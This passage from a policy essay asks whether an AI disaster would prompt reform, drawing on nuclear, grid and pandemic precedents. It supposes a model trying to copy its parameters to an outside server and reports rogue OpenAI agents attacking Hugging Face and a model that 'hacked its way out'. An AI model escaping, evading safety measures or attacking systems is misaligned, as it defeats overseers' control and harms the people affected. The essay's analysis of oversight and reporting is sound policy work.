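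Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, accepts that AI and nuclear technology differ greatly but thinks comparing them is still useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Some of the writers Hatz reviews think the Soviet Union refused because the plan would have preserved the American lead. Anyone designing an AI treaty can learn from that failure.

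The analogy can predict what would follow an AI disaster only if the two cases are alike in whatever made reform happen. The critics' objections therefore matter more for this use than for the ones Hatz defends.

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. This makes domestic reform easier, since a government can give orders to a company but not to a rival state. Private utilities also agreed to inspect one another after Three Mile Island, because they believed that one company's accident could close everyone's plants. AI companies do not yet believe that one company's accident could shut them all down.

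Critics also note that AI is a general-purpose technology with an enormous number of users. Electricity is too, and aviation has billions of passengers, but regulators in both industries deal mainly with the companies that make and operate the equipment. Whether that approach could work for AI depends on how many organisations can build the most capable models. In the CFR survey, 46 per cent of experts expected only two or three to be able to do so in 2035, and 54 per cent expected dozens.

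The commercial value of AI is a stronger objection. Banks protected a profitable derivatives business after 1998, and AI companies have at least as much to protect. But a valuable business also has more to lose from an accident. Nuclear liability law usually makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance, and Hatz reviews proposals for a similar arrangement for AI. Insurers would then have their own reasons to demand inspections.

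How hard it is to attribute an incident depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts its own model can keep records of what the model did, as OpenAI's identification of its agents showed, but there may be no such records for a model running on a criminal's computer. But several past reforms came without a consensus on the cause, so weak attribution would do the most harm to agreements that assign blame or compensation.

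The point that people can copy models is harder to answer. After Chernobyl, engineers could modify the other reactors of the same design because they knew where each one was. Once a company publishes a model's trained parameters, no government can find and correct all the copies. Hatz notes that supporters of AI chip controls, which they compare to uranium controls, recognise that released parameters could undermine their plan. Copying makes reform after a disaster less useful and strengthens the case for testing models before release.

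Verification is difficult too, because software is easy to hide and the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. Hatz cites Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and judged the problem manageable if governments concentrated on chips and prepared the methods in advance. The problem mainly affects agreements that set limits; a hotline, for example, needs no inspectors. Negotiators of the 1963 test ban reached agreement by leaving out the tests they could not easily verify. Governments could similarly begin with only the largest data centres, though they would miss dangerous work that needs few chips.

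After the bombing of Hiroshima, governments agreed that the bomb was terrible, but their talks on controlling it failed. Several of the works overstate how unified the response was when they contrast it with today's disagreement about AI risk.

### Three possible warning shots

The conditions that helped earlier reforms would be present to very different degrees in different AI disasters.

| Condition | Escape stopped inside a company | Week-long power failure in several countries | Epidemic made with AI help |
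|---|---|---|---|
| Ready proposal | Reporting rules | Reporting rules, shutdown powers and grid standards | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA |
| Trusted forum | Companies and their assessors | Electricity regulators, but no equivalent for AI | The World Health Organization, but not for AI |
| Known cause | Yes, within the company | Probably, after weeks | Possibly never |
| Harm in several countries | No | Yes | Yes |

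Suppose first that a model tries to copy its parameters to an outside server and the company's monitoring detects the attempt. Engineers would probably fix the weakness within days, as American engineers did after the false missile warnings of 1980. The European Union's voluntary code of practice might require a report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But European law exempts much testing before release, and the company could argue that an escape it had stopped was not a serious incident.

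If the episode became public, the most likely new institution would be a system for companies to share near misses, set up perhaps a year later. If the episode stayed secret, there would probably be no new institution. Regulators would still have no right to know about such events, and employees who reported them would have no protection.

A week-long power failure across several countries would be harder to ignore. Forecasters also consider this kind of event likely. Those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute most often expected major AI harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Past failures suggest that governments would first regulate the owners of the infrastructure. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. Within three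 weeks the US government ordered pipeline owners to report cyberattacks. After a blackout cut power to about 50 million Americans and Canadians in August 2003, Congress took two years to make grid reliability standards compulsory.

Both reforms put duties on the companies that ran the infrastructure. A blackout caused by AI would probably also lead to emergency orders for electricity companies within weeks. Rules for AI companies might follow in one or two years, or sooner if legislators had a bill ready. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported one candidate, a bipartisan proposal to make leading AI companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use. The proposal would do little against a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

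Governments could accept a duty to warn other countries within six to eighteen months, especially if the United States and China had their incident channel working by then. The response to Chernobyl suggests that inspections and limits on development would still be missing. The timing would also depend on what governments believed in the first few days. If the power failed during a crisis over Taiwan, officials might suspect a Chinese or American attack, and learning the real cause later might not undo their response.

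An epidemic would cause the most suffering but might lead to the least regulation of AI. Investigators would have to show that somebody made the pathogen and that an AI gave essential help, which would be hard if the person responsible had divided the questions among several accounts or used a model that kept no records. Meanwhile, health ministries would be treating patients and buying vaccines, quite possibly with AI's help, and AI companies could point to that help when anyone proposed restrictions.

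The anthrax attacks of 2001 are a reason not to be too pessimistic. Someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. In June 2002 Congress required laboratories holding dangerous pathogens to register, although the FBI did not publicly name its main suspect until 2008. The attack was plainly deliberate, which may have mattered more than knowing who did it.

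After an AI-assisted epidemic, governments could probably tighten rules for pathogens and synthetic DNA within one to three years, but a treaty would probably take longer, as the Pandemic Agreement has. Even a good biological treaty would leave a gap between health and AI regulation, because health officials have no authority over AI models and AI regulators might not know which biological information is dangerous. If whoever caused the epidemic had used a model that anyone could download, other people could keep using it whatever the treaty required.

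### Can reform keep up with new models?

OpenAI went from GPT-5.6, around June 2026, to GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, roughly 150 days later. At that pace, the notification convention entered into force just over one model generation after Chernobyl. The hotline began operating about two generations after the missile crisis ended, the Incidents at Sea Agreement came almost four generations after the *Ark Royal* collision, and the health regulations took nearly ten after SARS. One person who replied to Soares said that policy campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major law, which would be 15 to 24 generations.

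These comparisons are crude because version numbers do not measure danger and the interval between models may change. A requirement that companies report escapes can apply to every later model, but a law that lists particular capabilities may be out of date before it takes effect. Governments kept the Montreal Protocol up to date by reviewing its limits as the science improved.

The delay matters most if a worse event could follow the first. Suppose the chance of a worse event is 2 per cent each month. If a reform takes five months, the chance that the event comes first is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent. The chance rises to 38 per cent if the reform takes two years, and to 73 per cent if it takes about 64 months, as the Pandemic Agreement did to adopt.

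Fast development could also help reform, because it may produce more incidents, and legislators who miss one opportunity may soon get another. The companies and governments that responded in September 2026 did so after several disclosures. But people may get used to minor incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that each slightly more competent AI escape will seem like old news.

Their 2025 complaint that the world had mostly dismissed earlier signs is already partly out of date. After the attack on Hugging Face, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). It is less certain that they would show the same interest in a tenth such attack.

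### What could governments and companies prepare?

If reformers tend to adopt whatever proposal is available, it matters a great deal which one is ready. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Klonick (2026) warned in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. The head of Hugging Face, the company that suffered the attack, also distinguished between proposals, calling for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but not endorsing the shutdown bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

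A definition of what companies must report is the easiest thing to prepare. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), proposes that companies report critical incidents within about 72 hours. Its list includes the unauthorised removal of a model's parameters, harmful cyberattacks by AI, deception that gets past safety measures and significant loss of control. Because most of these are behaviours, the definition would include many near misses that American state laws do not cover.

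The proposal also lists "behaviors outside intended limits", which could describe almost any software error. Companies might then send so many reports that officials miss the important ones. A workable rule could require rapid reports only of escapes and attacks, and let companies report lesser problems confidentially, as pilots do. Ortega, in another study Hatz reviews, recommends that developers decide beforehand which events count. Regulators should probably check those decisions, since companies have an interest in keeping the list short.

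Attribution also needs preparation, because nobody can recover records that a company has deleted. Governments could require companies to keep logs of their own agents' actions for a fixed period, and to preserve conversations that appear to involve dangerous biology. These records would help after a power failure and perhaps after an epidemic. Keeping conversations reduces users' privacy somewhat and creates a target for thieves, so the case for keeping logs of internal tests is much stronger than the case for keeping ordinary chats.

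A forum would take longer to build. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit, describes a London meeting of more than 140 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. It followed a workshop on AI incidents with experts from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Such meetings help people agree on terms and get to know one another. But they have no permanent staff who could draft a convention in a month, as the IAEA's staff did in 1986, and no authority to make the United States and China attend.

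Governments and companies could also commit in advance to particular responses. A company might promise to suspend training if a model escaped, and to resume only after outside assessors had reported. OpenAI's pause in September shows that a company will sometimes pause voluntarily. Such a promise would be easy to break, but journalists, employees and insurers could hold the company to it. More ambitious draft agreements for an international halt already exist, with stages that start from present arrangements and methods for locating AI chips. Few governments would sign one now, but after a disaster they would at least have a draft to work from.

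Preparation can also affect how long a safeguard lasts. New START's fixed end date made it easier to lose, so legislators could write reporting duties that stay in force until repealed. They could also give companies a reason to defend the rules. If AI companies needed insurance and insurers relied on incident reports to set their prices, a well-run company would lose money when a careless competitor stopped reporting. Liability would strengthen that incentive. At the September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley summarised the principle, according to Liu, as "if you break it, you pay for it". Liability would work less well for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for a severe epidemic and compensation would not help the people who died.
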